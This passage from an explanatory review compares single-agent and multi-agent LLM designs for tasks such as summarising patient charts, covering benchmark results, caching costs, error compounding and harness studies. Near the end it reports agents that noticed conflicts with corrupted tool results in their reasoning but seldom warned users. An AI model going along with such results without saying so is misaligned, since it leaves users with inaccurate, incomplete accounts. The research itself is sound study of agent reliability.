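Even in software, the feedback is often unreliable. SWE-bench hides the tests that decide the score, so a system has to rely on the project's existing tests and any it writes itself. Agentless produced a test that seemed to reproduce the bug for 213 of the 300 problems, but the correct human fix passed that test in only 94 cases. Agentless reduces the damage by checking the existing tests first and ignoring the new one if no patch passes it.

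An agent summarising a patient's chart has no such tests to run. A stronger model might be better at noticing omissions, but the coding results are weak evidence for that because they mostly show models improving at work they can test. In Synthetic Hospital, the loop lowered even the strongest model's summary score.

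## Several agents against one agent on the same task

A summary of a patient's chart can't be checked by running automated tests, but a developer can have a second agent check it or divide the chart among several agents. Adding agents in these ways increases autonomy only if the models also get to make more decisions about evidence, next steps or when to stop. In MedAgentBoard, the nine agents that wrote plain-language summaries worked in a fixed order and did no better than a single model call. By contrast, mini-SWE-agent uses one model instance, which chooses every command itself.

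"Single agent" also means different things in different papers. In one of the studies below, the single agent picks its own steps and the teams follow preset rules, so a better result for the single agent is partly evidence for autonomy. In another, the single agent follows a fixed script.

### Six multi-agent systems and one agent on ten benchmarks

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, rebuilt six published multi-agent systems in one framework and compared each with a single agent called Core. All seven used GPT-4.1 and had the same tools, answer format and scoring. Core chooses its own steps, up to 15, and can call a search helper that can take up to 10 more. Each multi-agent system runs Core in different roles and combines the answers by its own rules. In LLM-Debate, for example, agents argue over candidate answers, and in Jarvis, a controller plans the task and assigns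 parts of it to other agents.

"Workflow lift" measures the change in accuracy and cost when a multi-agent system replaces Core. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over three runs of 3,302 problems.

| Benchmark | Core | EvoAgent | LLM-Debate | ChatEval | Jarvis | CAMEL | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 67.7 | 62.8 | 68.4 | 60.8 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 41.1 |
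| AIME (30 harder problems) | 48.9 | 36.7 | 27.8 | 4.4 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 17.8 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 94.2 | 94.0 | 93.4 | 85.3 | 88.8 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| DROP (questions on a passage) | 90.2 | 94.5 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 84.3 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 78.3 | 94.6 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 53.0 | 60.3 | 66.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 86.3 | 85.8 | 79.2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 60.5 | 70.2 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 85.0 | 81.2 | 94.7 | 85.5 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 61.1 |
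| MBPP (Python) | 68.5 | 72.2 | 72.9 | 76.1 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 73.8 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 63.1 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 59.7 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 63.1 | 65.6 | 53.2 | 85.3 | 43.0 | 60.4 | 67.6 |
| All problems | 76.7 | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 67.9 |
| Tokens, relative to Core | 1 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 4.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Only EvoAgent beat Core overall, by about three points in each run. Nearly two-thirds of its net gain came from the BBH benchmark, without which its lead would be 1.2 points. EvoAgent also searches for better prompts, so some of the gain may come from the prompts rather than from having several agents.

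The largest single gain was ChatEval's 22 points on IFEval, where it used almost 14 times as many tokens as Core. Explicit instructions may have helped by giving a second reader something to check a draft against. But ChatEval's discussions could also turn right answers into wrong ones. In one run on the GSM8K word problems, a program could read 371 of the first answers. By the end, 36 of these had gone from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. That net loss of about eight points is close to ChatEval's whole deficit against Core on GSM8K.

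All six systems beat Core on MBPP, and AutoGen did so with less than a fifth of Core's tokens. This suggests that Core's loop hurt its performance there. The study doesn't include a plain single call, which would have helped test this. It also doesn't test Core with ChatEval's budget, for instance by having it answer four times and taking a vote.

Fu and colleagues then tested the systems on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching and reading files. Jarvis got 77 right, compared with 62 for Core, and used fewer tokens. With the Qwen3-32B model, however, all six multi-agent systems did worse than Core. These were single runs, so the order could easily change if the tests were repeated.

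The best GAIA result came from a more autonomous system, Claude Code, which ran on GPT-4.1 and created its own agents during the task. It answered 110 questions correctly using about a ninth as many tokens as Core. But it had a different runtime and limits, and nobody ran it with only one agent, so the score may be due more to the harness than to the number of agents.

### One model playing every role

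Most multi-agent systems run the same model under several sets of instructions, so one instance could play all the roles in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anything is lost by doing this. The program keeps a single conversation and adds each role's instructions at the end when the workflow reaches that role. The model then replies with the whole conversation so far in its context. Code still decides the order of the roles, so the model gains no autonomy.

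The saving comes from the key-value cache, which stores what the model computed for earlier tokens so that it needn't compute it again. Separate agents begin with different instructions, so each usually has to process the shared material afresh. Suppose a task description is 1,000 tokens long, each of three roles has 100 tokens of instructions, and each writes 200 tokens. If every agent also reads the earlier answers, the input adds up as follows:

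separate agents = 1,100 + 1,300 + 1,500 = 3,900 tokens

one conversation = 1,100 + 300 + 300 = 1,700 tokens

Xu and colleagues tested workflows designed automatically by an earlier program, AFlow, and by their own, OneFlow, which favours fewer agents with longer instructions. Each table cell gives the score and then the total cost of running the benchmark with GPT-4o mini.

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one conversation |
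|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 / $0.20 | 91.1 / $0.20 | 91.6 / $0.03 | 92.1 / $0.02 |
| MBPP | 78.8 / $0.39 | 78.8 / $0.28 | 81.1 / $0.07 | 81.4 / $0.06 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 / $1.13 | 92.9 / $0.70 | 93.0 / $0.62 | 93.3 / $0.39 |
| MATH | 55.6 / $2.34 | 53.8 / $2.04 | 53.4 / $0.82 | 54.1 / $0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 / $1.44 | 68.4 / $0.53 | 73.5 / $0.28 | 73.5 / $0.28 |
| DROP | 83.1 / $0.77 | 81.1 / $0.35 | 81.1 / $0.32 | 81.7 / $0.28 |
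| Average score / total cost | 78.9 / $6.28 | 77.7 / $4.09 | 79.0 / $2.14 | 79.4 / $1.71 |

OneFlow's workflows scored as well in one conversation as with separate agents, and cost 20% less. AFlow's workflows cost 35% less in one conversation, but scored 1.2 points lower on average and 3.7 lower on HotpotQA. Workflow design affected cost more than merging the agents did, since switching from AFlow's separate agents to OneFlow's cut the cost by two-thirds at the same average score. A single call with a step-by-step prompt averaged 75.3, so the workflows' extra steps added about four points, whether one agent or several carried them out.

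The dollar savings are theoretical because the researchers couldn't control GPT-4o mini's cache, so they estimated the cost as if the model had processed each token only once. They measured a real cache with Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval, and it saved almost no time. AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds per problem in one conversation and 55.0 with separate agents. OneFlow's took 4.8 seconds in one conversation and 4.3 with separate agents. Accuracy rose from 86.8% to 90.5% with AFlow and barely changed with OneFlow.

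One instance of a model can't play roles assigned to different models, which might be a reason to keep separate agents. In a pilot, a workflow that mixed GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku never beat the best single-model workflow by more than 0.4 points. However, a program designed that mixture automatically, and a person might design a better one.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested tasks that require tools and repeated interaction. They combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five arrangements, for 260 configurations in all. Besides the single agent, the arrangements were:

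- **Independent:** several agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Debate:** the agents exchange messages and try to reach agreement.
- **Orchestrator:** one agent divides the work among the others and checks what they return.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the others, who can also message one another.

Every agent chose its own tool calls, whether it worked alone or in a team, so the comparison mainly varies the number of agents and how they communicate. The scores below are percentages averaged across models.

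| Task | One agent | Independent | Debate | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |
| Web browsing | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | not given | 28 |

On financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the score by 81% in relative terms. One agent could examine regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and each could start without the others' results. A single agent did these tasks one after another and did none of them in depth.

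The Minecraft tasks require combining materials in the right order, and every multi-agent arrangement did much worse than one agent. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had three different agents look up the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting, though the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages about these steps.

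Kim and colleagues report that they matched the budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but their other figures are inconsistent with that. The single agent and the hybrid team succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 45.2%), yet the single agent had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The teams probably used more tokens, which makes their gain in finance less impressive and also makes their failure at planning more striking. The reported budget is also small for reading company filings, so a single agent with a larger one might have closed some of the gap in finance.

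The researchers derive a rule of thumb from these results: extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Software repair fits the rule, but the office tasks don't quite fit, because debate added three points to a score of 63. The statistical support is weaker than the precise threshold suggests. In the regression, the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for the data coming from only six benchmarks. The contrast between finance and planning is a safer guide, because the two differ so much in whether their parts can be done separately.

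Coordination also grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns, or reasoning steps, to the number of agents, n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, so doubling the team nearly triples the turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a higher limit for building applications, where tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. But total tokens kept rising as the team grew, and using fewer tokens per agent doesn't mean the team built a better application.

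### How agents pass on mistakes

A team can catch one member's mistake or build on it. To measure the net effect, Kim and colleagues divide one failure rate by another:

error amplification = failure rate of the team / failure rate of one agent

Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The paper reports a ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for teams.

It also gives much larger figures, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These come from a different measure, which is based on token use and estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes, and the measure didn't significantly predict performance once the regression included the other features of coordination. The 17.2 is also odd because independent agents exchange no messages and, by the paper's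 own count, had no coordination failures.

The breakdown by type of error is easier to interpret.

| Error | Baseline | Independent | Debate | Orchestrator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | not given |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | not given |
| Drifting numbers | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
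| Coordination failure | none | none | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Coordination failures include misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents working from different versions of the facts. These failures were rare in systems with an orchestrator or a debate but common in the hybrid, which had the most complicated communication rules. The categories build on the earlier Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which groups 14 ways for such systems to fail into poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification.

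In the first row, an orchestrator cut omissions to well below the baseline. But these were cases where an agent lost track of something already established in its own work. An orchestrator can't notice that a patient's fall is missing from a summary if it has never seen the nurse's note about it.

Agents also go wrong by agreeing too readily. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed discussions on subjects including medical questions, coding and finance. Isolated mistakes in the first round were less of a problem than failures to correct errors or reach a sound decision, and many failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. Sometimes the majority suppressed one agent's correct answer. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often discussion helps, but the findings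 fit what happened to ChatEval's word problems. A dedicated checker can also agree too readily, as ReSUM's critic did when it sometimes approved a faulty summary.

### Separate contexts, and when to merge them

A developer who divides a job among agents must decide what each one passes on. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German article about Anthropic's October advice to fold subagents into one main loop, explains that every handoff is a summary and loses detail. It also describes problems at large companies, where teams build overlapping subagents, add conflicting rules to a shared prompt and test only their own part of the system, while nobody measures the final result.

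The replacement is one agent that loads instructions and tools when it needs them, much as the Munich agent chose from its library of skills. The only figure in KIberblick's account comes from an unnamed customer, whose single agent ran about twice as fast as its earlier multi-agent system. The speedup is plausible, but one customer's timing doesn't show whether the quality of the work changed.

Anthropic still sees a use for subagents. The best reason to use them is that a long session fills up with material the main agent no longer needs. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of adding a feature to a large project, which requires tracing how an existing service handles logins. Every file opened for the tracing stays in the context, making later replies slower and more expensive. A subagent can do the tracing in its own context and return only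 the answer. Willison also considers this the main value of subagents. He warns against creating dozens of specialists, since the main agent can debug or review its own work if it has enough tokens left.

Very large teams of agents can work well when a task splits into parts and a program can check each one. In November 2026, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and shared one database. A formal proof consists of many smaller results, and proof-checking software accepts or rejects each one, so an agent can build on another agent's result once the software has accepted it.

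A patient's record is harder to divide cleanly. If a record is too long for a single prompt, as the ten longest in Munich were, a developer could give each hospital admission to a separate model call. Each call would extract diagnoses, drug changes and unresolved problems, with references to the notes, and a final call would write the summary. The calls could run in parallel and in a fixed pattern, so the design needs several contexts but hardly any autonomy.

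When a patient's record is divided among several model calls, a fact's importance may depend on an admission that the call reading it doesn't receive. For example, the call that reads the March admission may leave out a slightly raised kidney result because it looks minor, even though the June admission includes a drug that damages the kidneys. The final call can't use a result that was left out of the summary. Having each call list all abnormal results, instead of writing a short summary, would reduce this risk but make the final prompt longer. If the whole record fits in one prompt, the developer can avoid the problem by not dividing it.

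## What an agent loop adds in cost and in failures

An agent working alone avoids the coordination failures of a team, but it rereads its history on every turn, which costs money. A long session can also fail in ways that a single call can't.

### Paying for the same text again

Suppose an agent starts with C tokens of instructions and notes, and each turn adds d tokens of model output and tool results. If the harness resends everything, then over n turns the model reads

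input tokens = nC + d × n(n − 1) / 2

The first term is the starting material, which the model reads n times. The second is the growing history, which adds nothing on the first turn, d tokens on the second, 2d on the third and so on. With 20,000 tokens at the start, 2,000 new tokens per turn and ten turns, the total is

10 × 20,000 + 2,000 × 45 = 290,000 tokens

A single call with the same material reads 20,000 tokens. Doubling the session to 20 turns brings the total to 780,000, because the number of tokens used to reread earlier turns grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. According to *The Harness Effect* (2026), agents in commercial use read about 100 tokens for every one they write, so input makes up nearly the whole bill.

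Caching lowers the price of rereading when a turn begins with text the model has already processed. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million tokens read from it. In the example, the agent writes each token to the cache once and reads it back on later turns.

| Design | Input tokens | Input cost |
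|---|---|---|
| Single call | 20,000 | $0.08 |
| Ten turns without caching | 290,000 | $1.16 |
| Ten turns with caching | 38,000 written, 252,000 read back | $0.24 |

Caching reduces the loop's input cost from 14.5 times that of a single call to three times. Output costs another $20 per million tokens. This adds $0.10 for an agent that writes 500 tokens on each of ten turns, and $0.01 for a single call that writes one 500-token page.

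Real savings can be about this large. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran web-research agents with and without caching. Caching cut costs by about 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80% with GPT-5.2, but by 28% to 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The discount is easy to lose, because the stored text has to match from the beginning. If a harness puts the current time at the top of the prompt, the model has to process everything after it again. Changing a tool's description has the same effect with Anthropic's models. The cache also normally expires after five minutes without use, so if an agent waits ten minutes for a doctor's approval, its operator would pay to store the whole history again.

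Caching makes rereading the history cheaper, but the amount of rereading still grows with the square of the number of turns. The harness has to shorten the history to stop that growth, for example by summarising old turns, and a summary can leave out something the agent needs later.

### Longer sessions without better answers

The formula treats the number of turns as given, but an agent decides how many to take. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. On average, a model's most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

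When the researchers ranked each problem's four runs by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents more often reopened and re-edited files they had already worked on.

The agents also used more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suspect that models can't reliably recognise a problem they can't solve, though harder problems do take more work. The models were poor at predicting their own token use before starting. A developer can limit token use by capping turns or spending. With a fixed workflow, the number of calls is usually known before the job starts.

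The study found that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, but this is a poor measure of how many tokens a loop adds because the tasks were different. OpenManus offers a better comparison, since it used at least 12 times as many tokens as its base model on the same clinical questions.

### Twenty steps at 98%

A loop also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance that every step succeeds is

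0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About a third of the sessions would contain at least one error. To complete all 20 steps without an error in 95% of sessions, the agent would need to be right 99.7% of the time at each step.

Real agents can do better than this, most obviously because they can correct themselves. An agent that fixes half of its errors is effectively 99% reliable per step and completes all 20 steps about 82% of the time. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult cases. Suppose nine charts in ten cause no errors, while in the tenth each step succeeds only 80% of the time. The average is still 98% per step, but the agent now gets through about 90% of the charts without an error. Many errors are also harmless. For example, a search with a misspelled drug name may only waste one turn.

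A model may become less reliable as its context fills with old tool results. If its reliability starts at 98% per step and drops by 0.2 percentage points with each step, its chance of completing 20 steps without a failure is about 45%, compared with about 67% if reliability stayed at 98%. An agent may also fail to correct a mistake, because once it has accepted a wrong result, it may interpret later evidence to fit.

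The same arithmetic applies to a fixed workflow with 20 calls, and finishing a page in a single call may also involve 20 judgments. But the workflow's developer knows what each step is and can test it separately. The formula's requirement that every step succeed is also too strict for a summary, since missing one note may leave out only one fact. Measurements of where agents fail are therefore more useful than the formula.

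### One model in five harnesses

*MedicalHarness*, the October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, provides such measurements for medical work. Its 107 tasks fall into four groups:

- **Calculation (32 tasks):** choosing the right medical calculators, finding the inputs in a patient's record and computing the results.
- **Long histories (23 tasks):** answering a short question from 70 to 100 past consultations, which together exceed the model's context window.
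- **Data workflows (28 tasks):** jobs such as listing every clinical trial a patient could join, or finding errors in a table of records.
- **Browser work (24 tasks):** jobs such as appealing against an insurer's refusal to pay, using several simulated websites.

The researchers ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each combination of model and harness attempted all 107 tasks three times, with different random seeds, for a total of 8,025 sessions. Each model had the same tasks and one-hour time limit in every harness.

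To see what caused the scores to vary, they treated each average score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run difference

The model effect is how far a model's average across all harnesses lies from the overall average, and the harness effect is the same measure for a harness, averaged across all models. The interaction measures how well a particular harness suits a given model. Squaring the effects of each kind and adding them up gives that kind's share of the total variation.

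| Source of variation | Calculation | Long histories | Data workflows | Browser work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| Harness | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Interaction | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Run to run | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |

The harness and its interaction with the model account for a quarter of the variation overall and 40% on long histories. These shares depend on which models and harnesses the researchers picked. Models with more similar abilities, for example, would make the harness look more important. The study also has no single-call condition, so it can't show whether using an agent helps at all, only how much the choice of agent system matters.

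No harness was best for every model and task. The leading harness was ahead by more than chance could explain in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task group. In both, it was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

### Sessions that end without an answer

Across the five models, 15% of the calculation sessions and 13% of the long-history sessions ended with no answer. The rate varied widely between harnesses. For the Qwen3.6 model on calculation tasks, it ranged from 0% to 54%. In the ZeroClaw harness, 50 of that model's 96 calculation sessions hit the one-hour limit.

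Wang and colleagues then compared scores only on the questions that every harness had answered. On those questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was just 0.02 to 0.06 for eight of the ten combinations of model and task group. So the harnesses differed mostly in how often they finished, and much less in how good their finished answers were. This supports the suspicion that lost sessions explain part of the loop's penalty in Synthetic Hospital.

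Agents also put some answers in the wrong place. The tasks asked for a file, but 14% of the calculation answers and 17% of the long-history answers appeared only in the agent's final message. The researchers counted them anyway. Scoring only the files would have lowered one model's long-history results from 0.55–0.71 to 0.20–0.43, depending on the harness, and greatly understated its ability to read a patient's history.

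ZeroClaw can remind the model when the answer file is missing, and turning the reminder on raised Qwen3.6's long-history score from 0.42 to 0.51. A reminder did not help GPT-OSS-120B in another harness, where all four answers filed after one were wrong.

Besides failing to finish tasks, agents made mistakes that a better harness can do little to prevent. The best combination of model and harness scored 0.16 on calculations, partly because agents often chose the right calculator but still got the value wrong. In trial screening, one model returned between 14 and 34 trials per patient on average, though fewer than five were suitable.

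### Removing one part at a time

The researchers also built a small harness with three parts they could switch off separately. The first summarises old turns when the context fills up. The second is a written plan that the model can update and that is included in the context on every turn. The third lists all the tools in the context, and without it the model has to find them through a search function. They limited each request to about 65,000 tokens so that the harness would need to summarise.

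The first row for each model in the table gives its score with the complete harness, and the other rows give how much the score changed when one part was turned off.

| Model | Condition | Calculation | Long histories | Data workflows | Browser work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | Complete harness | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| | No summaries | +0.01 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.39 |
| | No plan | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
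| | Tools hidden | 0.00 | −0.14 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Complete harness | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| | No summaries | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.17 |
| | No plan | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| | Tools hidden | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

Most of the changes smaller than 0.1 could be due to chance. The large ones are mainly in browser work, where a typical session took about 100 turns with Qwen3.6 and 176 with GPT-OSS-120B. Calculation sessions took 10 to 18 turns, and neither summaries nor a plan clearly changed their scores.

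Without summaries, the history outgrew the 65,000-token limit in 67 of Qwen3.6's 72 browser sessions and in 48 of GPT-OSS-120B's 65. These sessions used less than half as many tokens as before, but only because they broke off early, so a low token count can be a sign of failure. The limit also made overflow much more common than usual. With their usual context windows, the five commercial and open-source harnesses summarised the history in only 2% to 5% of sessions.

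Removing the plan made GPT-OSS-120B stop too soon. Its median browser session fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and it lost nearly all of its successes. Qwen3.6 did equally well on the browser tasks without a plan. On calculations, however, more of its sessions ended without the required file, 47 out of 96 compared with 24 when it had a plan. Its average score hardly changed, because most of those sessions would have scored close to zero anyway.

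With the tools hidden, the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a separate function. Both models usually found the right tool but then called it by its own name, which the harness rejected. This happened in 95 of Qwen3.6's 96 calculation sessions and tripled its token use for the same score. The developer could fix this by letting the model call a tool by its own name after finding it.

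Planning and memory help mainly when a task needs a long loop. A hospital summary that fits in one prompt, for example, has no history to compress and no hundred-turn session to keep on course. Models also may not use these parts when a harness includes them. Three of the five harnesses offered a library of skills in every session, but no model ever opened a skill. The Munich agent, by contrast, had to choose its skills before it did anything else.

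### When the tool is wrong

An agent can also call the right tool correctly and then rely on a false result. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this by corrupting the results that 14 models received from a web search, a program that runs code and a sub-agent that summarises documents.

In the sub-agent test, the model had to summarise three documents, given only their titles. It could ask the sub-agent about each one and get back a five-sentence summary, but never the document itself. The 45 documents were famous papers, nineteenth-century novels and papers published after the models' training. Each corrupted summary contained one false main claim. For example, the one for the paper that introduced the Transformer described the design as based on convolution instead of attention.

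The models repeated the false claim 40.1% of the time. On documents whose main claim they had stated correctly without the tool, they still repeated the false claim 26.8% of the time. When the corrupted summary kept all its true claims and added a false one, 27.3% of the final summaries included it.

Tools were still very useful when they worked. The researchers tested six of the models with accurate results as well, which allows a comparison.

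| Tool | Correct without the tool | Correct with accurate results | Repeated a false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 52.7% | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 27.6% | 68.1% | 39.0% |
| Code | 85.7% | 99.8% | 40.2% |

In a related test, models used a sub-agent's report to answer multiple-choice questions about long documents. They got 40.3% right without the report and 99.2% right with an accurate one, but chose the false answer 94.7% of the time when the report supported it. On these figures, using the report would be better than answering without it unless the report was wrong about the crucial fact more than 60% of the time. Delegating the reading is therefore worthwhile if the sub-agent is reasonably accurate, but the main agent will pass on most of its mistakes.

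Mistakes also carry over from one tool to the next. On problems where the agent had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, accuracy was above 98% when the tools returned correct results and between 20% and 26% when both returned false ones.

The agents often had some sign that a result was wrong. When two Qwen models gave a false answer from the code tool, a conflict was noted in their written reasoning in 88% to 96% of cases, and the right number appeared there in 64% to 73%. Yet across all models, only 4.2% of the false answers from search and code came with a warning to the user.

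This is partly a problem with tool use itself. When Yang and colleagues put the same false calculation in the prompt as a statement from the user, the models repeated it 1.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% when it came from the code tool. But with the document summaries, it made almost no difference whether the false text came from a sub-agent or was already in the prompt (39.0% against about 37%). A fixed workflow that passes summaries from one call to the next is therefore probably as vulnerable to false summaries as an agent is.

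### Which instructions helped

The researchers added one of three instructions to the prompt. "Compare" told the model to check the result against what it already knew and what the task required. "Verify" told it to make a different follow-up request if something conflicted. "Disclose" told it to report any conflict to the user. The table shows the results for the sub-agent. The last three columns give the share of false claims the models repeated for each kind of document.

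| Instruction | Correct with accurate summaries | False claims repeated | Famous papers | Novels | New papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 39.0% | 25.8% | 33.0% | 58.2% |
| Compare | 63.7% | 29.3% | 21.8% | 11.4% | 54.1% |
| Verify | 69.9% | 35.2% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 58.3% |
| Disclose | 66.4% | 38.0% | 26.4% | 32.1% | 55.4% |

"Compare" reduced false claims the most, but it also made the models reject some accurate summaries. The researchers prefer "Verify", which helped a little with all three tools and barely reduced accuracy. It may work better in practice than it did here, because the sub-agent always returned the same stored text however the model rephrased its request, so no follow-up could have uncovered the error.

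For a hospital, the column for new papers matters most, because a patient's chart is also new to the model. Every instruction left the rate on those papers above 54%, and most of the improvement came from the novels, which were already familiar to the models. Telling a hospital's agent to be sceptical of a sub-agent's summary will therefore probably achieve little by itself.

The experiment used only planted errors, so it can't show how often sub-agents make such mistakes on their own. It tested the strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.8, only on web search, where they still repeated about half of the false results.

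The agents in the summary test also could not look at the original document, while a hospital's system has the notes. Code can give the final check both the draft and the notes that each sentence cites, as MedAgentBrief's last stage does, so that the check relies on the record instead of the model's memory.
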